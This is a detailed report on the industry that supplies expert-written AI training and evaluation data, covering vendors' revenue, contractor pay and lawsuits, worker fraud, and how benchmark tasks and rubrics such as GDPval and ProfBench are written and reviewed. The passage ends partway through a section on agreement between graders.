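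Scale's loss of neutrality clearly mattered, since five people familiar with the situation described the same worry to Reuters. But the most emphatic accounts came from competitors who gained from it. Handshake's chief executive said demand had tripled overnight, and Turing's called neutrality "essential". If OpenAI's explanation is right, Scale was already losing work to vendors with better access to specialists, and the Meta deal sped that up.

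### The market in figures

*Feeding the machine* put developers' total spending on training data in 2025 at more than $10 billion, most of it from about five companies. This is a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders, and the figures for individual vendors are a little more reliable.

Of the suppliers, Mercor has the best-documented revenue. Documents seen by The Information put it at $614 million for the first half of 2026, with 91% coming from model developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the top customers. The $614 million was 70% more than Mercor's revenue for all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. 茄子, who summarised the story in Chinese, calls the 70% a year-on-year increase, which would mean much slower growth. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, agrees with The Information's version.

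Mercor's revenue is "gross", meaning it includes the money Mercor passes on to experts. About two thirds goes to experts, according to 茄子's summary of the same story, or roughly $410 million in six months. Divided among the roughly 30,000 professionals who Mercor says work on its platform each week, that would be about $525 per person per week. The headcount is probably out of date and individual earnings vary enormously, but the average suggests that most people do this work part-time or irregularly.

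Other vendors' figures use different definitions. Many are annualised, meaning that a recent month's revenue is projected over a year, which makes a fast-growing company look larger than its accounts do. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, cites Foody's statement that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, and Sacra estimates $3 billion for the end of October. Another story in The Information puts Handshake's annualised revenue from AI work at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. *Feeding the machine* had reported just over $150 million for the previous November. Handshake may have grown that fast in two months, or the November and January figures may count different things.

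| Vendor | Started with | Recent revenue figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Hiring software engineers | $614 million gross, first half of 2026 | Company documents seen by The Information |
| Handshake | Job site for students | Nearly $1 billion gross, annualised, 2026 | Two people familiar with its finances, via The Information |
| Surge AI | Human data for AI | About $1.2 billion, 2024 | A Forbes interview with its founder, via 虎嗅网 |
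| Scale AI | Labelling text and images | $870 million, 2024 | Sources cited by Reuters |
| Micro1 | Hiring software engineers | $100 million, annualised, mid-2025 | Reuters, via *Feeding the machine* |

Investors expect more growth. Snorkel AI, which used to sell only annotation software, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

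No public figure separates evaluation from training data for any of these companies. An employee of one supplier guessed that requests for training data outnumber those for evaluation by 10 or 20 to one. If Mercor's revenue were split the same way, evaluation would have brought in between $30 million and $55 million in the first half of 2026. But requests differ greatly in price, so the true amount could be well outside that range.

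### Few customers, thin margins

Dependence on a few buyers has badly hurt a data company before. Appen, an Australian annotation firm, earned 80% of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value fell by 97%, from the equivalent of $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by late 2025. According to The Information, Mercor faces a similar risk if a customer such as OpenAI or Anthropic switches to a rival.

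Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, and others reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach in the spring of 2026. Mercor's revenue kept rising, which is some evidence that the company can withstand losing a large customer while demand elsewhere is growing. This doesn't show what would happen if several developers cut their spending at once.

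According to 茄子, Mercor told investors that model developers would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with AI start-ups and large corporations providing the rest. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it also plans to open an Asian office and hopes to win Chinese developers as customers.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. At 56%, experts would receive less than half of what customers pay, but their hourly pay wouldn't necessarily fall, because a vendor can also raise its margin by selling the same dataset more than once. Mahapatra told 虎嗅网 that Mercor makes some datasets for one developer only and sells others to several. If a vendor pays experts $1 million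 for a set of tasks, for example, its margin is 33% if it sells the set to one developer for $1.5 million, and 50% if it sells the set to two developers for $1 million each.

### How a developer places an order

At OpenAI, a central data team manages the vendors, according to Palazzolo in The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*. At other developers, research teams or even single researchers sign their own contracts. The smaller contracts range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, so a new firm needs only a handful to reach $10 million in annualised revenue. Palazzolo sees this as a sign that vendors have little lasting protection from competitors.

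Chinese developers also differ in how they buy data. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek has staff who specialise in buying it, Kimi's developer rarely buys from outside, and MiniMax has only recently begun to set up a purchasing process. ByteDance merged several purchasing and quality-checking teams into one department.

A researcher who orders a test directly knows what it should measure and can explain that to the vendor without an intermediary. A central team sees orders from the whole company, so it can more easily compare vendors and notice when two of them deliver similar material.

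To quote a price, a vendor starts with what the experts normally earn and how long the work should take. It adds the cost of building any software environment, writing the scoring rules and finding errors. The developer then pays an agreed price per task or per project. The vendor pays many of the experts by the hour, though, so it loses money whenever a task takes longer than it estimated.

Estimates often go wrong because developers change their orders. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes a typical sequence. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and hires a vendor, whose chemists work until they have a large enough batch of data. The project then stops while the developer checks how the batch affected its model. If the developer returns with different requirements, each task may take longer, in which case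 the vendor has to accept a smaller profit, cut pay or make people work faster. The developer may also decide that it wants only organic chemists or that it has enough data.

### From advertisement to first task

Vendors find experts through job boards, professional networks and referrals. Mercor pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars, and some people have promoted it so aggressively that several Reddit forums have banned mentions of it. One screenwriter heard about Mercor through a link a colleague posted in a Facebook group for members of the writers' union. Handshake can recruit from its own job site, which more than a thousand college careers offices pay for and where about 20 million students and graduates have profiles.

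An automated interview usually comes next. Katya, the writer whose project was cancelled, answered questions on camera from an AI interviewer called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her CV. Labelbox, another vendor, calls its interviewer Zara. These interviews are so cheap that a vendor has no reason to limit how many it holds, and it can keep far more approved people in reserve than it needs. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three. Foody now says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, which is best read as the number of people it could approach.

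A successful applicant then receives a contract, agrees to a background check and installs monitoring software. The check can confirm that the named person exists and holds the claimed qualification, but it reveals little about whether they can write a clear task or judge someone else's work fairly. Some projects therefore add an entrance exam, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified. Such an exam measures the skill the project needs, but someone has to prepare trustworthy answers first.

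Mercor workers also describe taking assessments. When the company moved thousands of people to a new project that involved the same work, some asked whether they had to repeat all their assessments, but the project had no team leads to answer them.

The first paid tasks serve as a trial. A worker joins a chat channel, reads the instructions and starts, and reviewers check the results. Contractors have no right to further work, so a vendor can stop giving tasks to anyone whose work it doesn't like. At Surge, people log in to find an empty task list and often never learn why. One man with a master's degree in divinity, who had been teaching voice models to respond with suitable feeling, found that his tasks had disappeared and the support button on his page had stopped working. This removes weak contributors quickly, but people who never hear what they did wrong can't correct it.

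### Pay and sudden cancellations

Pay depends heavily on the profession. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), a reposted press feature, says that a dermatologist can earn $250 an hour through Mercor. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports rates of hundreds of dollars an hour for some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. The copywriting advertisement that Katya answered promised at least $45. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month, but most of the people in the feature couldn't count on regular work, whatever it paid.

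Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on. Katya earned $8 an hour less on her third project than on her first, although the work was nearly the same and she also had to find requests that the model would fail.

The largest documented pay cut affected people tagging Instagram videos for Meta, which isn't expert work. The project, called Musen, paid $21 an hour and had around 5,000 people in its chat workspace. Workers expected it to last until December 2025, but Mercor ended it in early November, citing "scope changes", and then invited them to do the same work on a new project for $16 an hour. "You don't just dump thousands of people," one contractor told Forbes, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states.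 A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that project-based contract work "can extend, pause, or end at any time", particularly as clients' needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. A senior employee at another large data company partly blamed developers, who leave vendors uninformed while they compare offers, so a vendor may train a thousand people for an order that never arrives.

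### The lawsuits

Workers filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's feature appeared in March 2026, following similar suits against Surge and Scale. Scale was settling. The central claim is that the companies misclassify workers as independent contractors, who get no overtime pay, paid leave, health cover or unemployment benefits. The plaintiffs argue that the companies exert "extraordinary control" over workers and should treat them as employees.

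Vendors sell work by verified human experts, so customers want them to monitor closely who does it and how. But the plaintiffs cite close supervision as a sign of employment. Relaxing these controls would help a vendor's legal argument but make its product worse.

If courts side with the workers, expert-written tests will probably cost more, and developers will find it harder to hire several hundred people for a week. Quality might improve, because people with steadier work would have more time to learn a project's standards. Glenn Danas, a partner at one of the law firms suing Mercor, warns that data companies could move the work to places where people will accept lower pay, since they can recruit almost anywhere.

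### Who actually did the work?

A developer that pays for a lawyer's judgment may receive work written by a chatbot. All data companies forbid contractors to use AI for their tasks, and their employees told Dzieza that keeping out AI-written work is a constant battle. If a model wrote the reference answer, a grader will compare the tested model's answer with another model's and may miss mistakes that both make. A model-written rubric may reward whatever that model tends to mention and leave out what only a practitioner would know.

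Deadlines make cheating more tempting. One retail expert's job was to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model would get wrong. Mercor cut her target time per task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, gave her request to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked them how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the text sounded AI-generated and make it sound more human. The resulting task might still have been difficult and correct, but the customer was paying for her knowledge of retail and couldn't tell how much of it went into the task.

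Honest workers also distort the records by underreporting their time. Chris, a former reality television writer, saw people disappear from a project after they admitted to exceeding the target time. He began switching off the timer while he read the instructions, and worked unpaid when a task took too long. If many people do this, a vendor's data will understate how long tasks take, and the vendor may set the next target too low.

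An applicant's identity is harder to check than their CV. A video interview shows who applied, but someone else can do the work afterwards, and a background check on a borrowed name may find nothing wrong. Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) shows that the problem is real. North Koreans who take remote jobs abroad commonly use other people's identities, so a company that hires thousands of people it never meets is an obvious target.

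Staff can bypass the screening too. According to Forbes, Mercor dismissed an early employee, the manager of a project for Anthropic, for embezzlement. In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, one former colleague alleges that the project needed doctoral-level expertise in computer science, and that the manager had his father, the only such expert he knew, do most of the work. The father may have done it well, but a customer who expects several independent experts doesn't get them if one person does most of the tasks.

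According to 虎嗅网, there is talk in the Chinese industry of experts lending their names to synthetic data. Checking these experts' degrees would not reveal the practice, because their credentials are real.

### Do the checks on experts work?

One old method is to mix tasks whose answers the vendor already knows in with the ordinary ones. Workers can't tell which they are, so poor results suggest carelessness or a lack of knowledge. How well this works depends on the number of planted tasks. Suppose a careful expert judges 95% of them correctly and a careless one 70%. With five planted tasks and no mistakes allowed, 77% of careful experts and 17% of careless ones pass. With 20 tasks and a pass mark of 17, 98% of careful experts and 11% of careless ones pass.

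Checking a worker with twenty planted tasks, whose answers the vendor already knows, costs almost nothing when the job is to spot stop signs. But if each task takes an expert an hour at $100, the vendor spends $2,000 per person on work it can't sell. The method also works only for judgments, because when an expert has to write a new task, nobody has the right answer in advance. And an expert who secretly uses a model to do the grading will pass if the planted tasks are easy enough for that model.

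AI-text detectors look for patterns typical of machine writing. They can be applied to new tasks, but they examine only the wording, which is why the retail expert had a chatbot rewrite hers. A detector may also flag an honest professional who writes in a formal, standardised style, as lawyers and doctors often do. If it wrongly flagged a few texts in every hundred, a vendor that automatically dismissed anyone flagged would soon lose good contributors.

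Monitoring software records how the work was done. Mercor uses a program called Insightful, which tracks working time to the second and everything the person does on the computer. It can deduct minutes it classifies as unproductive, and it prompts people who stop typing to confirm whether they were working. A log or recording can show that someone opened a chatbot or pasted in a finished answer, but not what happened on another device or while the program was off. The software may also count ten minutes of careful contract reading as idle time and deduct it, even though that reading is part of the work the customer is paying for.

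The evidence that these checks work is weak. The Lowdown Blog says that monitoring at Mercor has caught some contractors using AI, so the checks stop at least some cheating, but Dzieza's retail expert got round them with little effort. Neither account gives the share of cheats who are caught, and the number caught isn't enough to work it out without knowing how many escaped. A vendor could estimate that share by secretly asking some trusted experts to submit AI-written work and seeing how much of it the checks caught, then publish the result.

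Allowing enough time would probably help more. Someone given eight hours for an eight-hour task has less reason to cheat than someone given three and a half, but longer deadlines would reduce the vendor's margin or raise the price.

### Selling the test and then the remedy

Bing Liu, Scale's head of research, told The Verge that the company plans to sell developers tests and then the data their models lack. Mercor offers a similar sequence to large corporations. It builds a benchmark from a company's own workflows, and the results help identify where a model needs more training, which Mercor also sells. According to 虎嗅网, Mercor presents its new research department as covering the full loop from evaluation to data to training.

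Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* presents four of the company's public benchmarks, which cover short professional questions, longer office work by agents, accounting and software engineering. A link labelled "Work with us" appears next to the description. Mercor also publishes *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which shows how few occupations public tests cover.

The commercial logic is clearest in Mercor's extensions of other organisations' benchmarks. Mercor had its experts write new questions for BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, and scores fell sharply.

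| Model | Original BrowseComp | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% |

The extension is useful to developers because it separates these five models more widely and changes their order. Their scores span almost 26 percentage points on Mercor's version, compared with only about six on the original. But developers can't tell from the results alone why the scores fell. The models may have seen the public questions or their answers in training, or Mercor's questions may be harder. Mercor profits either way, because its catalogue of training data includes sets named after other organisations' benchmarks.

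A vendor's interests can affect a test even if the vendor doesn't cheat. It chooses the professions, and it has good reason to choose ones where models do badly and customers have money. It may also keep only the tasks that a strong model fails, which raises the share of tasks with errors. Suppose that 5% of draft tasks have a wrong reference answer, that the model is marked wrong on all of these, and that it also fails 30% of the sound ones. About 15% of the tasks the vendor keeps will then be faulty. If a better model fails only 10% of the sound tasks, the faulty share rises to about 34%. Unless reviewers remove the faulty tasks, the benchmark will look just as hard, but more of its difficulty will come from mistakes.

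Three things limit the damage. Mercor links to the data and code for three of the four APEX benchmarks, so outsiders can inspect those tasks, but for the accounting benchmark it links only to a paper and a blog post. A vendor also needs scores to rise after customers buy its data, so it has a reason to avoid tasks that nobody could pass. Large developers can train a model on a sample and measure the effect before they order more.

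That last protection is weaker for the corporate customers Mercor now wants, because a bank or an insurer is less likely to have a research team that can test whether the diagnosis was right. If the same vendor writes the test, sells the training and then runs the test again, a higher score may show only that the model has improved at that vendor's kind of task. The customer would learn more from a second test written by a firm that had no part in the training and has nothing to sell afterwards.

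## How is a test task written and reviewed before delivery?

The fullest public accounts of this work come from the buyers of two benchmarks, OpenAI for GDPval and NVIDIA for ProfBench. Both used vendors but didn't name them. Patwardhan and colleagues thank "our vendor partners" at the end of the GDPval paper but don't describe what those partners did. Wang and colleagues report that a vendor recruited and managed the experts for ProfBench, and that NVIDIA checked that each one passed a test before starting.

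### The brief

The buyer first decides what the tasks should cover. For GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations, then used O*NET to spread the tasks over each occupation's work. O*NET is a US Department of Labor database of each occupation's typical tasks, skills and activities. Task writers matched every request they wrote to entries in the database, which makes gaps and repetition easier to spot. The 220 public tasks involve 25 of the 35 skills in the database but only 208 of its 1,470 occupational tasks. General skills such as writing come up in almost any assignment, so a set of tests can cover most of the skills long before it covers most of what people do at work.

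Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), who work for the vendor Handshake, chose the 100 tasks in *BankerToolBench* after consulting 322 investment bankers about what junior bankers do. Financial modelling makes up 37% of the tasks, valuation 30%, and client and marketing material 27%.

NVIDIA's brief for ProfBench mostly covered the form and difficulty of the tasks. Each request had to be something the expert might give a junior colleague, lead to a report of several pages, use only public documents, and be hard for the best models of July 2025. Within those limits, the experts chose subjects from their own fields, so they knew the material well, but the benchmark's coverage depended on who had signed up.

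### Who writes the tasks

The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. On average, they had 14 years' experience. Applicants went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of them.

*Xpertbench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark from ByteDance, reports testing candidates more directly. They first sat an exam in their field, then wrote a trial task under the project's real instructions, and a senior expert reviewed the task. This takes more of the reviewers' time than a quiz, but a quiz can't show whether someone writes clear tasks.

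Buyers also limit how much one person contributes, since every author has favourite subjects and habits. ByteDance allowed three tasks per expert and NVIDIA five. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation and had at least five qualified professionals in each, so the average could have been as high as six tasks per person.

### The request, the files and the reference answer

Experts base GDPval's tasks on their own work, though OpenAI says the deliverable may be a real piece of work or one made to resemble real work. About two thirds of the tasks have at least one reference file, and some have dozens. The names of private individuals are fictitious.

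The author has to decide how much to explain, and that choice affects the model's score. An employee who gets a one-line request from a manager usually knows the client, the house style and where the files are. A model has none of this information unless the author writes it down. GDPval's requests include the full context. When OpenAI shortened them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse.

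Newer benchmarks tend to include less explanation in their requests. Requests in *DeepFinance* (2026), a test of private equity and investment banking work, average 240 words, about 29% shorter than GDPval's, although a professional would need about 27 hours to complete one. Short requests are closer to those people get at work, and they test whether the model can find the information it needs. They also leave more room for reasonable interpretations that the author didn't intend.

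Attached files can also be too long for the models being tested. ProfBench tasks originally came with an average of 142 pages each, and one document ran to 838 pages. Many models couldn't take in that much text at once, so NVIDIA had the task writers cut each PDF to 20 pages or fewer, which lowered the average to about 25 pages per task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this made the tasks substantially easier. An expert had already found the relevant pages, which is a large part of the work in a real research assignment.

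### What makes a good criterion

GDPval has rubrics, but its headline scores come from side-by-side comparisons. ProfBench relies entirely on rubrics, and its paper describes how experts wrote them. Its 80 tasks average 31 criteria each, and every criterion came with a justification and a level of importance. About half of the criteria are rated "major" and a quarter "critical".

ProfBench's model grader is given only the response and one criterion at a time, so each criterion has to make sense without the request or the rest of the rubric. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Handshake, includes a style guide with an example of a criterion that doesn't: "States that the P/E is equivalent to 22.2x." A grader can't tell which company or year this refers to. The improved version specifies T-Mobile and 2024.

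A criterion should also contain only one claim and leave no doubt about what counts as a pass. Take an invented criterion for the letter about renewing a lease:

> Correctly explains the renewal deadline and its consequences.

A grader has to know the deadline already to apply this, and has to decide how much explanation is enough. A letter that gives the right date but no consequences half meets the criterion, and there is no half mark. It works better as two criteria:

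> States that the client must give written notice by 31 March 2027.
>
> States that the lease ends on 30 September 2027 if the client gives no notice.

Someone with no legal training can now mark the letter. The expert's knowledge has gone into the dates.

Double counting is harder to spot because each criterion can look fine by itself. Suppose the notice date is worth 10 points and the end of the lease 5. If the author adds "Gives the client an accurate timetable" for another 5 points, a letter with the wrong notice date fails that criterion too, so it loses 15 points out of 20 instead of 10 out of 15.

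Numerical criteria need a tolerance, because two correct calculations may round differently, but a tolerance that is too wide can let wrong answers pass. In one ProfBench chemistry task, the model must calculate how much sodium hydroxide solution brings a mixture of two acids to pH 7, and how much neutralises both acids completely. The criterion for pH 7 allows 119.38 millilitres, plus or minus 1 millilitre. Complete neutralisation takes exactly 120 millilitres, which falls inside that range. A response that confuses the two, a common student error, would therefore pass, but it would fail if the tolerance were 0.1 millilitres.

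A criterion can also be too narrow, like the SWE-bench test that accepted only a function called `get_annotation`. Under the instructions in *Rubricon*, the criterion's author checks whether a response could get the main question wrong and still pass, and whether one could reach the right answer by another valid route and fail. If either is possible, the author should rewrite the criterion, drop it or give it little weight.

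Experts agree less about criteria that begin "Does not". The style guide in *Rubricon* recommends them for catching likely mistakes, but a later step in the same process flags many of them because an empty response would pass a criterion such as "Does not fabricate data". HealthBench avoids this problem by subtracting points for faults, so a response earns nothing for merely avoiding one.

The reviewers of ProfBench worked from a longer list of rules. Wang and colleagues had planned to publish it, but their vendor considered some of it confidential.

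### A trial against current models

Before a task is final, someone usually runs it on existing models. ProfBench's vendor used OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and the task's author marked all three responses against every criterion. The models met between 45% and 52% of the criteria, so the tasks were neither trivial nor impossible. Marking real responses also helps the author find ambiguous criteria, because they have to decide whether an actual sentence satisfies each one.

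If every model fails, the task may be very hard or broken. A founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is a warning sign unless another expert has completed the task without seeing the answer (a "blind solve"). For training tasks, several of their interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

Some buyers make difficulty a condition of acceptance. ByteDance's panel kept only tasks that were substantially difficult for the best models. GDPval's published review stages don't include this condition, and its automated screening only flagged tasks that looked too simple. This makes GDPval easier, but it avoids the higher share of faulty tasks that results from selecting tasks because models fail them.

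Trial responses can also expose individual bad criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues collect five responses from a strong model and three from a weak one, then calculate for each criterion:

edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate

If two of the five strong responses and all three weak ones pass a criterion, its edge is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Any criterion with an edge below −0.1 is removed, on the assumption that a better model should do better. With only eight responses, this is a rough guide. A criterion could also have a negative edge because the stronger model really is worse at something, such as keeping to a word limit, so an expert should look at the criterion before deleting it.

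### Review and sign-off

In GDPval, OpenAI's models screened each submission first. They flagged tasks that didn't fit the occupation, didn't mainly involve a computer, seemed likely to take only five minutes or had no files attached. Task writers could ignore the flags, and the models didn't edit the tasks.

Human review then had at least three stages. A generalist checked that the task followed the project's rules. Someone from the occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. Another expert then worked with the author to revise the task until it was good enough. OpenAI's researchers also checked samples of the approved tasks.

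Patwardhan and colleagues report an average of five human reviews per task. OpenAI's announcement also gives an average of five, but seems to count checks by models as reviews.

Most reviewers were drawn from the authors. OpenAI's staff initially read every task themselves, picked the people who consistently wrote good ones, and trained them to review. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who then found and trained others. Promoting authors gives a project reviewers who know what a good task looks like, but if the training contained a mistake, authors and reviewers would probably share it.

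ProfBench usually kept the same reviewer on a task throughout, and it follows one physics task through all the steps. The task's author had asked for a 3×3 matrix describing how an atom's quantum states change around a closed loop. The reviewer found the problem mathematically precise but recommended major edits, because the request didn't specify the basis (the set of reference states) for the matrix or whether an unsimplified product was acceptable. A grader might therefore have rejected a correct answer that looked different from the expected one.

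The author made the changes, the reviewer approved the request, and the author wrote the rubric. Several criteria used symbols defined only in earlier criteria, so a grader who saw one criterion at a time could not understand them. The reviewer supplied revised wording, and the author updated the rubric. The reviewer approved it, then checked the author's marks for the three model responses and recommended small changes before signing off.

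Reviewers marked 41.4% of the benchmark's criteria, or about 1,000 of roughly 2,450, as needing improvement. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of their high standards. It is also evidence that highly qualified people who have passed a test often write faulty criteria on the first attempt. The figure includes faults ranging from a missing definition to a wrong fact, so it doesn't show how many would have changed a score. But a vendor that skipped this review to save money would deliver all of them uncorrected.

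One drawback of close cooperation is that a reviewer who has rewritten a criterion can no longer check it independently. A blind solve is more independent, because the second expert starts from the request alone, but it takes as long as doing the task again. At seven hours each, blind solves of all 1,320 GDPval tasks would take more than 9,000 hours of professional time.

An easier check is to score the reference answer with the rubric. If the expert's answer scores poorly, either the answer or the rubric needs work. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written responses did not score highly under its rubrics, so they treated the responses as examples instead of ideal answers.

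Bankers reviewed every criterion marked "critical" in Lau and colleagues' *BankerToolBench* and confirmed that a deliverable that failed it would be unacceptable to a client. These criteria warranted the extra check because each carries ten times the weight of a minor one.

At the end, a reviewer accepts the task, returns it or rejects it. For *Xpertbench*, a second expert from the same field reviewed every rubric line by line and sent it back until no problems remained. Senior experts then spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. Tasks that nobody could repair were heavily rewritten or dropped.

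Even thorough review leaves some faults. The experts who later graded GDPval rated 89% of the requests as well specified and about 8% as not specific enough. Tkachenko and colleagues, who wanted reliable expert rubrics for their own study, left out ProfBench's chemistry tasks because of vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision, even though reviewers had approved all of those criteria.

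### Where language models draft the material

Writing rubrics by hand takes many specialists. HealthBench needed 262 physicians, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Developers of new benchmarks have therefore begun to use models for some of the drafting, though NVIDIA banned models at every stage of ProfBench.

ByteDance had Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro draft each *Xpertbench* rubric from the request and the expert's reference answer. Experts then developed the draft into detailed criteria and set the weights. Vendors forbid secret chatbot use, but here everyone involved knows which parts came from a model. An expert who starts from a draft may still be slower to notice what is missing than one who writes the rubric from scratch.

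In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a method for evaluating financial research, experts write a library of general principles for good investment research. A model turns these into criteria for a bank of 200 task types, a model from a different family reviews the criteria, and the experts only screen the results. If the experts correct a principle and rebuild the task bank, the change reaches every later rubric, though a mistake in the library would spread just as widely.

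*RubricBench*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), provides the clearest measurement of what models miss. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had already picked the better one. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, tidier or more confident. For each request, two annotators independently wrote a short rubric without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their versions.

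Zhang and colleagues then had models pick the better response in three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, and with the human rubric. The figures below are the percentage of pairs on which the model agreed with people, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
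| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |

Human-written rubrics improved accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points over rubrics the models wrote themselves. The same models did the judging each time, so most of the difference must come from the criteria. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% accuracy however many rubrics it generated, but reached 75% with just two human-written criteria per task.

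In one example of a flawed model-written rubric, a user asks what savings of 120,000 will come to after 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. Under the human-written rubric, a response that asks for the missing rate scores higher. The model's rubric is based on whether the arithmetic is right, so a response that assumes 3% and calculates a figure scores higher instead.

Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria that human annotators wrote, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched none of the human ones. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is a little harsh, since some may be reasonable points that the annotators left out.

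The gap may be a different size on professional tests. The requests in *RubricBench* are mostly chat, coding and science questions, and most of its rubrics have four to six criteria, compared with 31 in ProfBench and 150 in *BankerToolBench*. Current models are also several generations newer than those it tested. But the gap for Gemini 3 Pro was only about five points smaller than for the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so it had narrowed only slowly as models improved.

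Tkachenko and colleagues tested rubrics written by GPT-5.1 on professional material, including ProfBench's finance, consulting and physics tasks. They used the rubrics to rank responses from eight other models, then compared that ranking with the one from experts' rubrics. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the correlation averaged 0.36 for a single draft. Their full method, which picks the best of five drafts, searches for gaps and removes weak criteria, reached 0.43. That is too low to replace the expert, although 1 isn't a realistic target because two experts' rubrics wouldn't produce identical rankings either.

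Handshake draws the same conclusion and recommends that human experts always review and improve the generated rubrics. It sells expert work, so it has an interest in giving that advice, but it would also profit from needing fewer expert hours. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that off-the-shelf models write rubrics that don't closely resemble human ones. Showing the models a few examples helped modestly, and training them on human rubrics helped more.

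*Rubricon* describes a step that flags criteria that reward a response for saying "I don't know" instead of making a reasonable assumption and carrying on. This step would probably reject the human rubric in the savings example. Flagging such criteria may well be right for a banker's valuation, because a manager wants a number with the assumptions stated, but it could encourage bad advice for a member of the public planning a pension. Somebody who knows the work has to decide which case applies, and models have so far done worst at this part of rubric writing.

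A further risk is that a model may have an advantage on a test it helped write. Wang and colleagues point to DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers. The same model then scored more than 97% of the available marks on every dimension, far ahead of its competitors. Wang and colleagues were presenting a rival benchmark, but a buyer would still have reason to be suspicious of such a result.

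### Hours and cost per task

Published figures for expert time measure different things.

| Benchmark | Expert time per task | What it covers | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About 7 hours on average | Doing the task | OpenAI, from authors' estimates that reviewers checked |
| ProfBench | 10 to 20 hours | Writing the request and rubric, marking three responses | NVIDIA, the buyer |
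| BankerToolBench | 5 hours on average, 21 at most | Doing the task | Handshake, a vendor |
| DeepFinance | 27.1 hours on average | Doing the task | Julius Research, its creator |

Task times in GDPval vary widely. The paper's summary statistics for the full set list a median of 4 hours, a maximum of 605 hours and a mean of 8.6 hours, although the main text gives the average as seven.

Patwardhan and colleagues put the average value of a GDPval task at $391 and the median at $147. They multiplied the time a professional needs by the median US wage for the occupation, so the figures estimate what an employer would pay for the work rather than the cost of making the test. The figures leave out the reviews, the vendor's margin and the higher pay that experienced people can demand. The paper doesn't disclose what the experts were paid, only that they were "well compensated".

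The best source on prices is still Barber and Denain's interviews. Founders of supplier companies and a researcher at a smaller developer put most tasks between $200 and $2,000. One founder had seen $20,000 as a rare possibility, a figure that comes up for especially complex software tasks. These prices are more for training tasks than for tests, and all come from people's recollections.

ProfBench's hours suggest that a carefully made test task belongs near the top of that range or above it. At an assumed $100 an hour, 10 to 20 hours of an author's time costs $1,000 to $2,000. With a gross margin of 33%, like Mercor's in the second quarter of 2026, the price would be about $1,500 to $3,000, not counting the reviewer's time. A *DeepFinance* task would cost much more. Paying a banker $150 an hour to do one once would cost about $4,000, not counting the time to write its 84 criteria.

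Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a buyer pays four to five times as much for exclusive rights to a task. A supplier would charge roughly that much if it otherwise expected to sell the same task to four or five developers.

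## How far do experts agree when they grade the same work?

Two qualified people can grade the same response with the same rubric and give different marks. Benchmark owners measure how often this happens because it limits how precise a score can be. If two bankers disagree on three judgments in ten, a small gap between two models' scores may depend on which banker graded them.

### Correcting for chance

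Raw agreement is the share of judgments on which two graders match. It looks high whenever most responses pass, because two graders who pass nearly everything will usually match even if neither reads carefully. For example, two graders who each pass 90 of the same 100 criteria might agree on 86.

| | Grader B: met | Grader B: not met |
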